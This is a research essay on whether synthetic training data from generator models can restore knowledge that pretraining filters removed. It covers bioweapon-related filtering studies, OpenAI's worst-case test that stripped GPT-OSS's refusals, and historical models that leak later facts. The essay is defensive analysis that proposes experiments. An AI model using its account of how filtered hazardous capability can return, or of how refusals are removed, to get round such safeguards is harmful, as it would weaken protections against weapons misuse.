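The main test of filtering for biological risk largely avoided model-written web text. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on text from a collection called DCLM. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) explain in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that DCLM's pool of 240 trillion tokens contains only Common Crawl pages from before 2023. ChatGPT had come out just weeks before that cutoff. A developer that crawls the web today gets far more model-written text. It still has one advantage over a developer that commissions synthetic text, because the crawled pages are part of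 the web corpus and the filter examines them like any others.

Mohri and colleagues found that large models are good at learning from poor text. They added web documents with the words in random order to a small training corpus. A model with 15 million parameters got worse at predicting normal text, but one with 330 million, after enough training, did better with the jumbled documents than with most of them removed. The researchers suggest that the larger model still learns which words go together, such as "France" and "Paris". Shuffling the words would damage a laboratory procedure more than most text, because the order of the steps matters, and the experiment did not test anything so specific.

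Mohri and colleagues conclude that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter training data for quality. A developer that stopped filtering for quality would keep many pages that quality filters now discard, including low-quality generated ones, and would have only its hazard filter to catch any hazardous text in them.

### What filtering the corpus limits

Information theory gives a simple way to describe the gap. The mutual information between some facts and a text, measured in bits, is how much the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about the facts. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let H be the hazardous facts, W the filtered corpus and S the synthetic data, including any token probabilities. Then

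I(H; W, S) = I(H; W) + I(H; S | W)

The left side is how much the corpus and the synthetic data together reveal about the hazardous facts. I(H; W) is how much the corpus reveals alone. I(H; S | W) is how much the synthetic data adds for a reader who already has the corpus.

As a harmless example, suppose a student model needs two bits of information to learn which of four equally likely temperatures keeps a certain vaccine stable. If the filtered corpus rules out two of the temperatures, it supplies one bit. A generated lesson that names the right temperature supplies the other, so the student learns the whole fact even though the filtered corpus alone left two possible answers.

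Filtering the corpus lowers I(H; W) but does not limit I(H; S | W), which it can even raise. The lesson would add zero bits if the corpus still stated the temperature, but it adds two once the filter has deleted every mention. Generated text can therefore add information to a filtered model even when it would add none to an ordinary one.

A developer can limit I(H; S | W) in other ways. This quantity is zero if a simple program makes the synthetic data by shuffling sentences from the corpus, because the program adds no knowledge of its own. If a language model writes the data using only prompts drawn from the corpus, the data can add at most the knowledge the generator has beyond the corpus. The developer therefore has to restrict the generator's knowledge, its output, or the part of that output that reaches the student.

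However, the formula has a large gap because it assumes a reader who sees every consequence of the text at once, and real models don't. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) show how much difference this makes in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. They started with 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has a generator list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how pairs and triples of them are related. With GPT-4 as the generator, this produced 455 million tokens. After training on them, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of questions about the articles without access to them during the test, up from 39.5%.

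By the formula, most of that text had no value, because it restated what the articles already contained. GPT-4's own memory is unlikely to explain the improvement, since GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the articles. Yang and colleagues argue that the generator rearranged the knowledge and made connections explicit. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a model trained on both may not learn that A is linked to C unless a third passage includes that link.

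Yang and colleagues describe this with a simple mathematical model in which the source contains random links between items, and the generator adds any link it can reach by following a chain of them. If there are 1,000 items and each links to two others on average, the source contains only 0.2% of the possible links, but by their formula the chains reach about 63%. They call the full set of facts that follow from a source its "deductive closure".

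A generator could therefore help a student towards hazardous knowledge by spelling out what follows from permitted facts, even if the generator had been filtered too. The 63% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for biology, because the model counts every chain as a fact. In science, most chains of related facts don't yield a new one, and many laboratory details are measurements that nobody could deduce. The result still helps explain why Glarou and Jaggi call even refined filtering only a proxy for what a model will eventually learn from the remaining text.

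The formula also gives every bit equal weight, so a minor detail can count as much as the one step that makes a method work. It doesn't account for whether the student can use what it has read, which depends heavily on how the text presents the information.

### Why varied text teaches better than copies

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as the person's birthday, university and employer. They trained small models on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and tested them with questions about the other half.

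The models trained on one biography per person, repeated hundreds of times, could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Those trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, answered 96.6% correctly. Different wording alone raised the score to 41%, and using five different sentence orders alone raised it to 70%.

The researchers looked inside the models to find out why. A model trained on a single biography of each person could rarely predict an employer from the name alone. It usually needed the earlier sentences too, as if it had learned that someone with this birthday and this degree works at that company. When the biographies varied in wording and order, the name was the only reliable clue, so the model linked each fact directly to the name and could retrieve it when a question mentioned only the name.

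Later studies found the same pattern with real documents. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles that contained the answers to a set of obscure questions. They held the amount of generated text at about 4 billion words for each method and compared the results:

| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| no further training | 7% |
| the articles, repeated | 16% |
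| paraphrases | 26% |
| generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

In Active Reading, the generator proposes ways to study each article, such as making a timeline or drawing an analogy, and then writes text using each one. Paraphrases stopped helping fairly early, probably because there are only so many ways to reword a page. Yang and colleagues also found that paraphrases fell well behind EntiGraph as the amount of text grew, and that training on the original articles alone made the model slightly worse.

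Quantity still matters if the text is varied. Tang and colleagues taught a model the contents of 200 Wikipedia passages, and it answered 58.2% of the questions when trained on five generated versions of each passage and 70.7% when trained on 27. Training methods can substitute for some of this variety. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts part of the input during training, which improves learning by itself and works best combined with paraphrases.

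Developers of synthetic data want this variety for ordinary reasons. The team that built the synthetic dataset Cosmopedia wanted broad coverage with few duplicates, and in a Hugging Face post it recommends varying the source material, format and audience. But if a generator covers the same dangerous method in a lesson, a quiz and a discussion, a student model may learn it better than it would have from the single paper that the filter deleted.

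Synthetic data could also help a model learn from hazardous documents the filter missed. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of their invented people several biographies, the models got better at answering questions about the others as well. In another test, they mixed questions and answers about half the people into the main training data, and the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, despite having seen only one biography of each person. A hazardous document that gets past a filter might be almost useless to a model trained on plain web pages, yet usable by one that has also seen millions of harmless quiz questions. This is only a possibility, because nobody has tested it on a filtered subject and invented biographies are far more uniform than scientific papers.

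### A worked example

Suppose a developer adds 50 billion tokens of synthetic data to a filtered model's training, and 0.5% of them, or 250 million, are about the removed subject. The developer then screens the data and removes the text it finds on that subject.

| Screening | Tokens left on the subject | Compared with the 305 million in the relearning test |
|---|---|---|
| none | 250 million | 82% |
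| catches 80% | 50 million | 16% |
| catches 98% | 5 million | 1.6% |

A screen that catches 98% leaves a tenth as much text as one that catches 80%. The comparison with O'Brien and colleagues' relearning test is only a rough guide, because 305 million tokens is not a threshold at which knowledge returns, and a model may learn more from a token in one dataset than from a token in the other.

A million tokens of introductory lessons might contain less hazardous detail than one of the papers in the relearning test. But the papers may state each fact once, in technical language, whereas a generator may explain it several times in several ways. To teach models invented facts, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used 200 to 300 documents per fact in each language, averaging about 20 tokens each, or roughly 5,000 tokens per fact. At that rate, 5 million tokens would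 be enough for about a thousand facts if every token were about those facts, which is very unlikely for text that a screen missed.

The stage of training matters too. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned with a rate of 0.00002, which is normal for fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues found that 0.00001 worked poorly when they tried to teach a model facts from a growing number of articles. They got better results by raising the rate to 0.0003, closer to the rates used in pretraining, and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text. The model then recalled the target facts about as well as before, even when text about them made up only 2.5% of the mix, as long as it trained on that text for the same number of steps.

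Diluting hazardous text in a large corpus is therefore not much of a safeguard by itself. A model may learn more per token from synthetic data in midtraining than from the same text in a cautious fine-tuning run. But 2.5% is five times the share in the example before screening, and 250 times the share after a screen that catches 98%. Lin and colleagues also chose their text to teach particular facts. To learn the effect of the hazardous tokens its own screen misses, a developer would have to train a model on them and test it.

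### Biology, chemistry and cyber

The example fits biology best, if O'Brien and colleagues are right that precise knowledge comes from relatively few documents. The lessons most likely to return that knowledge are on recognisable subjects, such as microbiology and medicine, so a developer at least knows which lessons to check.

Chemistry probably allows more inference from permitted facts than biology does. Students learn general types of reaction from a textbook and apply them to compounds it never mentions. A model trained on plenty of ordinary chemistry might similarly work out part of a dangerous synthesis without a generator describing it. The model would still lack many practical details, such as conditions that chemists found by trial and error, but these could return through generated text much as a biological method could.

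Cyber skill is different because much of it is ordinary programming skill. To find a weakness in a program, a model has to understand what the code does and notice where it could go wrong, just as it does when fixing a bug. The phi-1 model, trained on a small amount of web code and generated exercises, solved 50.6% of the problems on a standard coding test at its first attempt. Such exercises can teach programming without mentioning attacks. The generated sessions in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* teach a model to carry out tasks on a command line, which both administrators and intruders do. Code is also a much larger part of synthetic data than science is. NVIDIA's list has 9.6 million code samples, over 13 times the number on science.

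A filter can still remove write-ups of known vulnerabilities and attack tools. This made Roland and colleagues' models worse at predicting cybersecurity text, but predicting text is different from finding a new flaw in unfamiliar software. A generator might return the details of a known attack, just as it might return a laboratory method. It may have little of the broader skill of finding new flaws to return, because a developer that wants its model to program well will not have filtered out the code that teaches that skill.

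## Has synthetic data been seen to return hazardous knowledge?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of reintroduction. Such a test would involve training a filtered model on ordinary text from an unfiltered generator and measuring its hazardous knowledge before and after. The existing evidence comes from experiments with other aims. The most relevant was an attempt to further reduce a filtered model's hazardous knowledge, which partly had the opposite effect.

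### Training on deliberately false papers

O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that teaching a model falsehoods about biological threats might be more useful than only keeping true facts out, because anyone who later fine-tuned the model would have to overwrite its errors as well as supply the facts. The idea looked promising, since researchers at Anthropic had already planted false beliefs in models by training them on generated documents.

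The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers from their relearning test in two ways. In the "weak" version, Claude kept the elementary biology and replaced the advanced material with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. In the "strong" version, it kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the information with school-level cell biology, which made the text close to nonsense. The researchers then mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data of strongly filtered models.

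The false papers seemed to make relearning slightly slower, but only on the multiple-choice test. Otherwise they didn't improve on filtering alone, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues published these results as charts, without a table of scores. The page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered model in the same family, lists scores for 15 of the family's 18 models but omits both false-paper models. The models are public, so anyone could measure the rise precisely.

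O'Brien and colleagues hadn't expected this, and their explanation is tentative. They suggest that "biology-flavored" text made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary and concepts, which helped them guess answers they hadn't learned. They also suspect that the models didn't learn a consistent set of errors from the false papers, because Claude rewrote each paper separately. Two papers might give the same protein different wrong functions, so a model trained on both would be unlikely to learn either.

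Another possibility is that some true facts survived the rewriting. O'Brien and colleagues say that false text can't teach correct facts "if done correctly", but Claude had to falsify more than 24,000 technical papers and could easily have missed some facts. The papers include some that the test's creators used to write the questions, so a surviving fact could be the answer to one.

If that happened, the experiment was a small but unusual case of reintroduction. Claude was given the hazardous papers, so the facts would have come from them rather than from its training. A generator asked to write biology lessons for a developer would usually have only its training to draw on, so the experiment can't show how much hazardous knowledge a generator reveals without such papers. It does show that a developer can train a filtered model on synthetic biology text meant to lower its score and raise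 the score instead.

### Knowledge or test-taking?

O'Brien and colleagues' explanation fits their other results. To find guessable questions in WMDP-Bio, they tested three models with the questions hidden. The models scored 50% to 55%, and all three got the same 405 questions right. The unfiltered model answered 73% of those 405 correctly and the filtered models 49% and 57%, a much wider gap than the roughly 9 points on the remaining questions. Training on a lot of biology may therefore help greatly with guessable questions, although the unfiltered model may simply have learned more of the answers.

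The stricter multiple-choice test leaves those 405 out, so guessing could explain the effect of the false papers on that test only if the other 868 questions still contain subtler clues. That is plausible, since every test of this kind has some.

They also measured how much practice with the test format helps. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from the training data of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, after removing any that their word list flagged. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap barely changed. If the practice questions had taught the biology that filtering had removed, the filtered model should have gained more, because it had more of it to learn.

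EleutherAI also gives scores from before and after midtraining, when about a fifth of the text was instruction data. In the table, "separate" refers to the version of the test that scores each answer on its own.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice, before and after | Separate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 38.3%, 43.0% | 36.1%, 36.3% |
| strong | strong | 33.3%, 35.4% | 25.7%, 24.4% |
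| strong | weak | 33.3%, 34.0% | 25.7%, 26.8% |
| weak | weak | 33.5%, 35.3% | 24.7%, 25.7% |
| weak | strong | 33.5%, 36.8% | 24.7%, 25.2% |

Every model improved at multiple choice, but scores on the separate version barely changed. The model with strong filtering at both stages gained 2 points at multiple choice and lost 1 on the separate version. Changes this small are hard to tell from chance. With 868 questions, the sampling error on a single score is about 1.6 points, and O'Brien and colleagues' tables list the same strongly filtered model at 35.4% in one place and 34.7% in another.

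The separate version does seem able to detect hazardous text that gets past a filter. A model trained with a much laxer filter, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of midtraining documents, scored 29.4% on it. The models in the table with stricter filters scored between 24% and 27%.

A rise of 2 or 3 points in multiple choice is therefore poor evidence that knowledge has returned. For the false-paper models, some fairly cheap checks could settle the matter:

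- Hide the questions and show only the options. If the models improve by the same amount, they have become better guessers.
- Search the rewritten papers for the answers to the test questions. If the gains are concentrated on questions whose answers survived, the models learned facts.
- See which wrong answers the models choose. A model that learned from the false papers should tend to pick the errors they contain.
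- Train another filtered model on rewritten papers about general biology. The WMDP-Bio collection comes with 66,360 such papers, selected to avoid the test's subjects. A similar rise would point to familiarity with biology writing.

The second check is the most useful for detecting reintroduction because it compares a single model's results on different questions. Familiarity with the style should help the model about equally on each question, whether or not the answer survived.

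### Generated science in the midtraining mix

The midtraining data already contained some ordinary synthetic science from CAMEL, a collection of model-written questions and answers, with 20,000 documents each on biology, chemistry and physics. O'Brien and colleagues don't name the generator, which was probably OpenAI's GPT-4. The examples they print look like closed-book generation, with a question followed by a list of points and no source document.

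Each of these sets had only about 10 million tokens, or 0.02% of the mix. The instruction collection Flan had 8.4 billion tokens, but it consists mostly of existing datasets recast as instructions, so it is weak evidence about what generators write.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered these sources along with the rest of the midtraining data. They report that most of the CAMEL documents they saw among the deletions contained biology related to the subject they were removing. They print two examples, one with a question about how protein levels relate to the progression of prostate cancer and one with a question about how chemists could modify amoxicillin to work against drug-resistant bacteria. Both answers are general and read like a lecture outline.

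Ordinary synthetic science text therefore contains some material close enough to the filtered subject for a filter to delete it, even when nobody asked for anything dangerous. This supports the first step in the argument that synthetic data can reintroduce filtered knowledge. But the material falls well short of hazardous knowledge, and neither printed example would help anyone build a weapon.

The same filters also deleted a lot of text unrelated to the subject. They removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, and a question about protecting C# code from copying on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In Flan, they removed an article on deadly viruses, but also a translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues think most of the StackExchange deletions were mistakes, and suspect that Flan's many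 translation tasks confused a classifier trained only on English.

This review is the closest their work comes to an audit of instruction data for hazardous biology, and they call it "modest". They charted how many documents each filter removed from each source, but they did not label a sample by hand to find out how many of the deletions were correct or how much the filters missed. A proper audit would have experts label a sample and would report the results separately for each generator. It would also have to cover the reasoning traces in newer datasets.

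The models' scores also cannot show what CAMEL would have done without a filter, because the filtered models saw only the documents that passed. A model with filtered pretraining and unfiltered midtraining would have come closer to showing this, but it is the one obvious combination missing from the family. Even in that model, any rise in scores would probably have come from the academic papers in the mix, which outweighed the CAMEL biology set by more than a thousand to one.

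### OpenAI's worst-case test of GPT-OSS

OpenAI used a generator more deliberately in 2025, before it released the weights of GPT-OSS. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make the model. They removed its refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the model's pretraining data, so the study also tested a filtered model.

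The biology training included, among other things, a set of laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes for GPT-OSS to find. The researchers made this set because early versions of the model fell furthest short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. After the training, GPT-OSS still didn't reach the experts' level on that task. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would add little to the biological risk from models already available, and released them.

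This doesn't show how much the altered protocols contributed, because the researchers never trained a version without them. The original protocols came from the internet, and o3 added the mistakes. GPT-OSS could also browse the web during training and testing, so a better score might reflect better searching. The result sets a limit on what the whole package achieved on that task with that model, but it provides almost no evidence about lessons or answers that a generator writes from memory.

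OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half for GPT-OSS, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After the same training to stop them refusing, the two models scored about the same on biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and add that attackers might not quickly gain much by putting the biology text back.

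Reintroduction could explain that result, if later training data written by other models restored what the cuts removed. But halving the data is a mild enough step that it could also explain the result by itself. In the experiment with hidden labels, Roland and colleagues found that leaving in half of the text on a subject preserved most of the ability. Telling the two explanations apart would require scores from each stage of GPT-OSS's training and a list of the models that generated its later data.

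METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for calling a model highly capable. The altered protocols were OpenAI's response to an urgent recommendation to use training data closer to ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in protocols. Another recommendation led OpenAI to rerun its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because the earlier version had overstated their performance.

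OpenAI asked METR only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. METR's review also describes a case outside OpenAI's assumptions, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own purposes, might accidentally increase its dangerous abilities, and then publishes the new weights. A developer who trains on synthetic data is in a similar situation, which the worst-case test wasn't designed to cover.

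### When the added data is harmless

Reintroduction requires hazardous facts to reach the student, but a model can also become more dangerous without them. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that harmless output from a stronger model can raise a weaker model's hazardous capability. Their weaker models were standard open models, so the result doesn't test filtering.

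Image generators show a similar effect. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on up to 8 million captioned pictures, varying the share that a classifier had marked as violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe. They tested the models mostly on prompts designed to produce unsafe images. The model trained without any marked pictures still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% when the original 1.2% of marked pictures was left in. When they fine-tuned the filtered model on a small set of safe photographs, its rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

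The photographs can't have taught the model the scenes the filter had removed, because they didn't show any. The switch from generated pictures to real ones may explain the higher unsafe output. The original training pictures all came from other image generators, and when the researchers trained a new model on 1.5 million filtered real images instead, its unsafe output was also higher, at 23.1%. These results suggest that a model can combine safe parts into an unsafe picture, though a language model probably can't produce a laboratory measurement that way.

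Dilution also had a different effect in the image experiment than in the text experiments. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures did more harm in a set of 1 million than in a set of 8 million, and training for twice as long on the same mix made almost no difference. Lin and colleagues found nearly the reverse for facts, which a model could learn from a small share of the mix if it trained on them for enough steps. Generating unsafe images is closer to a propensity than to knowledge, so the image result is not a good reason to expect dilution to stop a model from learning hazardous facts.

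### What ordinary chat training did

Rathi and Radford came closest to running the missing experiment, though again their aim was different. They trained their largest filtered models to hold a conversation using smol-smoltalk, an existing chat dataset probably written largely by other models. They then asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies.

On medical questions, the token-filtered models answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model and gave coherent, relevant replies about a quarter as often. They did roughly as well as the unfiltered model on everyday requests. So a normal round of chat training did not restore their medical knowledge to anything near the unfiltered model's level, which is the best evidence that filtered knowledge does not return automatically.

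This evidence is limited, however. A dataset for teaching small models to chat may contain very little medicine, and one that explained diseases in detail could have had a different effect. Filtering whole documents, which is what most developers do, had a milder effect on the answers. That could be because document filtering removed less in the first place, or because those models were better able to use whatever medicine the chat data contained. Rathi and Radford had no reason to separate these explanations, and they had no comparison group trained on chat data without medicine.

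### The experiment nobody has run

O'Brien and colleagues, like Glarou and Jaggi, tested relearning by fine-tuning their filtered models on text about the removed subject, as an attacker would. These tests don't show whether a developer's synthetic data would return the knowledge, because that data covers many subjects and only a small, unknown part of it concerns the removed one.

Testing this properly takes more than a score before and after, because midtraining and quiz practice both raise scores without returning any knowledge. The experiment would need several copies of the same filtered model, each trained on the same amount of text in the same format:

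| Text added to the filtered model | What the comparison is for |
|---|---|
| ordinary answers and lessons from an unfiltered generator | the effect in question |
| replies to the same prompts from a filtered generator | removes only the generator's hazardous knowledge |
| the unfiltered generator's text on history, law and other distant subjects | measures the benefit of practice with questions and answers |
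| ordinary text plus a known amount on the removed subject | shows whether the test would notice a return |

The prompts would have to be the kind developers really use, with no requests for the filtered subject. An unfiltered model should also be trained on the first two kinds of text, to show how much any model gains from them.

The share of lost knowledge that the generator returned would then be

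(G − F) / (U − F)

where G is the filtered model's score after training on the unfiltered generator's text, F is its score after training on the filtered generator's text, and U is the unfiltered model's score after training on the latter. Suppose that the filtered model starts at 34% and ends at 38% with the first generator and 36% with the second, while the unfiltered model ends at 45%. The generator's knowledge accounts for 2 of the 9 missing points, or 22%. Someone who looked only at the rise from 34% to 38% would have blamed it for twice as much.

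Maiwald and colleagues used part of this design for their protein models. They fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered models on the same mixture of viral and non-viral data, then compared how well each ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins that they had held back. They scored this with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The filtered model began 0.116 behind. After fine-tuning, it was 0.063 behind on viral proteins and 0.010 behind on others. They could have seen the filtered model improve without this comparison, but they needed the unfiltered model to see that about half of the gap remained.

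A 2-point effect like the one in the example would be hard to detect with existing tests. If the scores were independent, distinguishing it from chance would take around 4,500 questions, over five times as many as the stricter multiple-choice test has. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the number somewhat. Researchers could learn more by choosing a few hundred harmless facts that the filter removed, checking which ones the generator states in its text, and seeing whether the student learns only those. They could then trace each recovered fact to the passage it came from.

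They should also run a relearning test at the end, because synthetic data might leave a model unable to answer questions but quicker to learn the answers, which a quiz alone wouldn't reveal. They should tune the learning rate for this test, as Glarou and Jaggi did for their fine-tuning, to avoid mistaking a badly run attack for a strong defence.

Much of the expensive work is already done. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models under a $476,000 computing contract and have released them, including copies from before midtraining. EleutherAI suggests post-training them as "valuable future work". It is harder to find two generators that differ only in what their developers filtered. The filtered models in that family can't serve as generators because they don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves.

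A cheaper experiment would use one unfiltered generator throughout and, for the comparison group, replace every passage on the removed subject with one on something else. It would miss anything the generator conveys without stating it, but it would measure the main route, which is text that states the knowledge directly. Medicine would be a good subject to try first. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exams, so any regained knowledge would be easy to see, and the researchers could publish all of the text.

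## What happens with other excluded knowledge, such as later events and test questions?

Some researchers keep knowledge out of a model for reasons unrelated to weapons. A historian may want a model with no knowledge of the First World War. An economist who tests a trading strategy on the news of 2015 needs a model that hasn't read about 2016, because otherwise the results reflect hindsight, a problem called lookahead bias. And anyone who reports a model's exam scores wants a model that hasn't trained on the exam.

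Researchers who exclude later events or test questions remove text from the pretraining data, as a biosecurity team would, and face the same difficulty. Most of the material for turning a pretrained model into an assistant comes from modern chatbots, whose training covered the excluded events, such as a war or changes in share prices, and probably the exam questions. But this knowledge is harmless, so anyone can check for a leak by asking the model who won a later election, and can publish the reply.

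### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. To teach it to converse, they made their own instruction-answer pairs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides, whose regular structure converts easily into questions and answers. Many public sets of such pairs existed, but they didn't use them or try to filter them because the pairs would "bake in anachronistic knowledge, style, and expectations" about how a chat assistant behaves.

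Levine and colleagues still needed modern models to improve the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated talkie's replies to synthetic prompts, and training favoured the higher-rated ones. On prompts held back for testing, the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The team then trained talkie on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

An earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of the rating stage "speaking in listicles", a style it is very unlikely to have learned from etiquette manuals. The judge only chose among replies that talkie had produced, so it could easily pass on a preference for lists but not a fact missing from those replies. Facts could enter more directly through the conversations with Claude Opus, because half of each conversation is modern text. Levine and colleagues report no test of whether either stage added later knowledge.

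Levine and colleagues found a generator adding facts at a much earlier stage, when they turned scanned pages into text. Modern transcription systems use language models that can read images. These systems are more accurate than older ones, but they also inserted modern facts into the old pages. Copying out a page is the most closely grounded task a generator can have, so other source-grounded rewriting could add facts too. Levine and colleagues don't give a rate, so the insertions may have been rare.

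Avoiding the modern systems reduced performance. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues are now building their own transcription system for historical text.

Talkie's most conspicuous leak probably came from its pretraining data instead. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong year. Levine and colleagues attribute this to imperfect filtering. Their filter scored whole documents for anachronistic phrases and could miss an old book with a modern introduction or a modern document with the wrong date attached. The 13-billion-parameter model also has some knowledge of the United Nations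 and the division of Germany.

A post about talkie on Simon Willison's blog mentions both possible sources of contamination: late text in the corpus and fine-tuning with help from modern models. The Roosevelt answer could have come from either. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning is one way to investigate, and another group has since done this.

### A model from 1913

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They wanted to keep out modern vocabulary and attitudes as well as modern facts, and they doubted that asking a chatbot to write in an old-fashioned way would be enough.

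They therefore restricted each answer to words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. An answer based on an account of a harvest couldn't mention a tractor unless the account did. A script checked every answer and discarded those that broke the rules.

The rules for the questions were looser. Claude Opus wrote them for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for anachronisms. Luo and colleagues then trained TypewriterLM to write questions and used it to build a set of 287,860 question-answer pairs. They fine-tuned one version of the model on this set and another on the original 1,000 pairs plus 30 longer dialogues.

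Luo and colleagues built HISTORY-EVENT to look for leaks, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The model receives a one-line description of an event and has to explain what happened and when. They dropped descriptions that gave the year, and events that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got wrong, which left 1,744. Gemini also marked the replies. The table uses the relaxed standard, under which a reply counts if it adds at least one correct detail to the description.

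| Model | Answers used in fine-tuning | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | none | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie | historical manuals, then Claude's ratings and chats | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | none | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, large set | restricted to words in the source | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, small set | restricted to words in the source | 20.5% | 0.3% |
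| GPT-1900 | written freely by modern models | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning raised talkie's score on later events from about three to about nine out of 1,025, while its score on earlier events rose sixfold. The first increase might suggest that Claude passed on knowledge of later events through the chats. But fine-tuning also makes a model better at answering questions, so it should bring out whatever was already in the weights about either period. That is enough to explain all nine events, though a few could still have come from the chats.

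GPT-1900 leaked the least of the fine-tuned models, even though its makers used modern answers with no restriction on vocabulary. But it is also less than half the size of TypewriterLM and recalled fewer earlier events than TypewriterLM's fine-tuned versions. The models' corpora and cutoffs differ too, so the table can't show whether restricting the answers made any difference.

Luo and colleagues also measured how badly each model predicts the event descriptions, in bits per byte. Talkie needed 41% more bits for later events than for earlier ones before fine-tuning and 42% more afterwards. TypewriterLM needed 30% more before and 30% to 32% more afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore didn't narrow the average gap in either model, but an average over a thousand events would hardly change if a model learned ten of them.

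The strict standard requires the right year as well as a correct detail, and only one late event met it in any model. TypewriterLM, after fine-tuning on the large restricted set, correctly dated the International Labour Organization to 1919. Luo and colleagues haven't found the source. They traced two other leaks, on the founding of Czechoslovakia and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that had run for decades. The library records gave the year each series began, so a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* that discusses Martin Luther King was treated as a document from 1789.

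A mistake like this can also get past the word restriction, which only limits what the generator adds to the source. If the source passage comes from a misdated volume, an answer made only of the passage's words can state a later fact and still pass the check.

Nobody has fine-tuned the same historical model on restricted answers and on unrestricted ones, then counted the leaks from each. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *DatedGPT*. They trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write about 60,000 question-answer pairs for each year under a similar word restriction. They also fine-tuned other groups' date-limited models on these pairs and compared them with the versions those groups had released. One model's average score on general tests rose from 40.3% to 44.0%, so restricted answers needn't make a model less capable. But they compared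 only ability. Testing both versions on later events as well would have given them most of the missing experiment.

### Screening answers from modern models

Finance researchers have also tried keeping the modern answers and screening them. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) present ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of small models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They begin with a formal condition for a test without leaks. For a document r, let t = 1 if the model trained on r and D = 1 if r is in the test. Then

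Pr(t = 1 | D = 1) = Pr(t = 1)

The condition is that learning that a document is in the test shouldn't change the probability that the model trained on it. He and colleagues show that it is enough for this to hold separately for pretraining and for instruction tuning. Checking the dates of the web pages used in pretraining establishes whether the condition holds for pretraining, but not whether it holds for instruction tuning. Similarly, filtering the pretraining corpus doesn't establish that the instruction tuning data is free of the excluded knowledge.

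However, the condition applies to documents, and a generator can pass on a fact without copying the document that contains it. A chatbot's answer from 2023 might mention an election result without matching any news story in the test. The model would then learn the result even though the condition held. The information formula given earlier is stricter because it counts a fact however it is worded.

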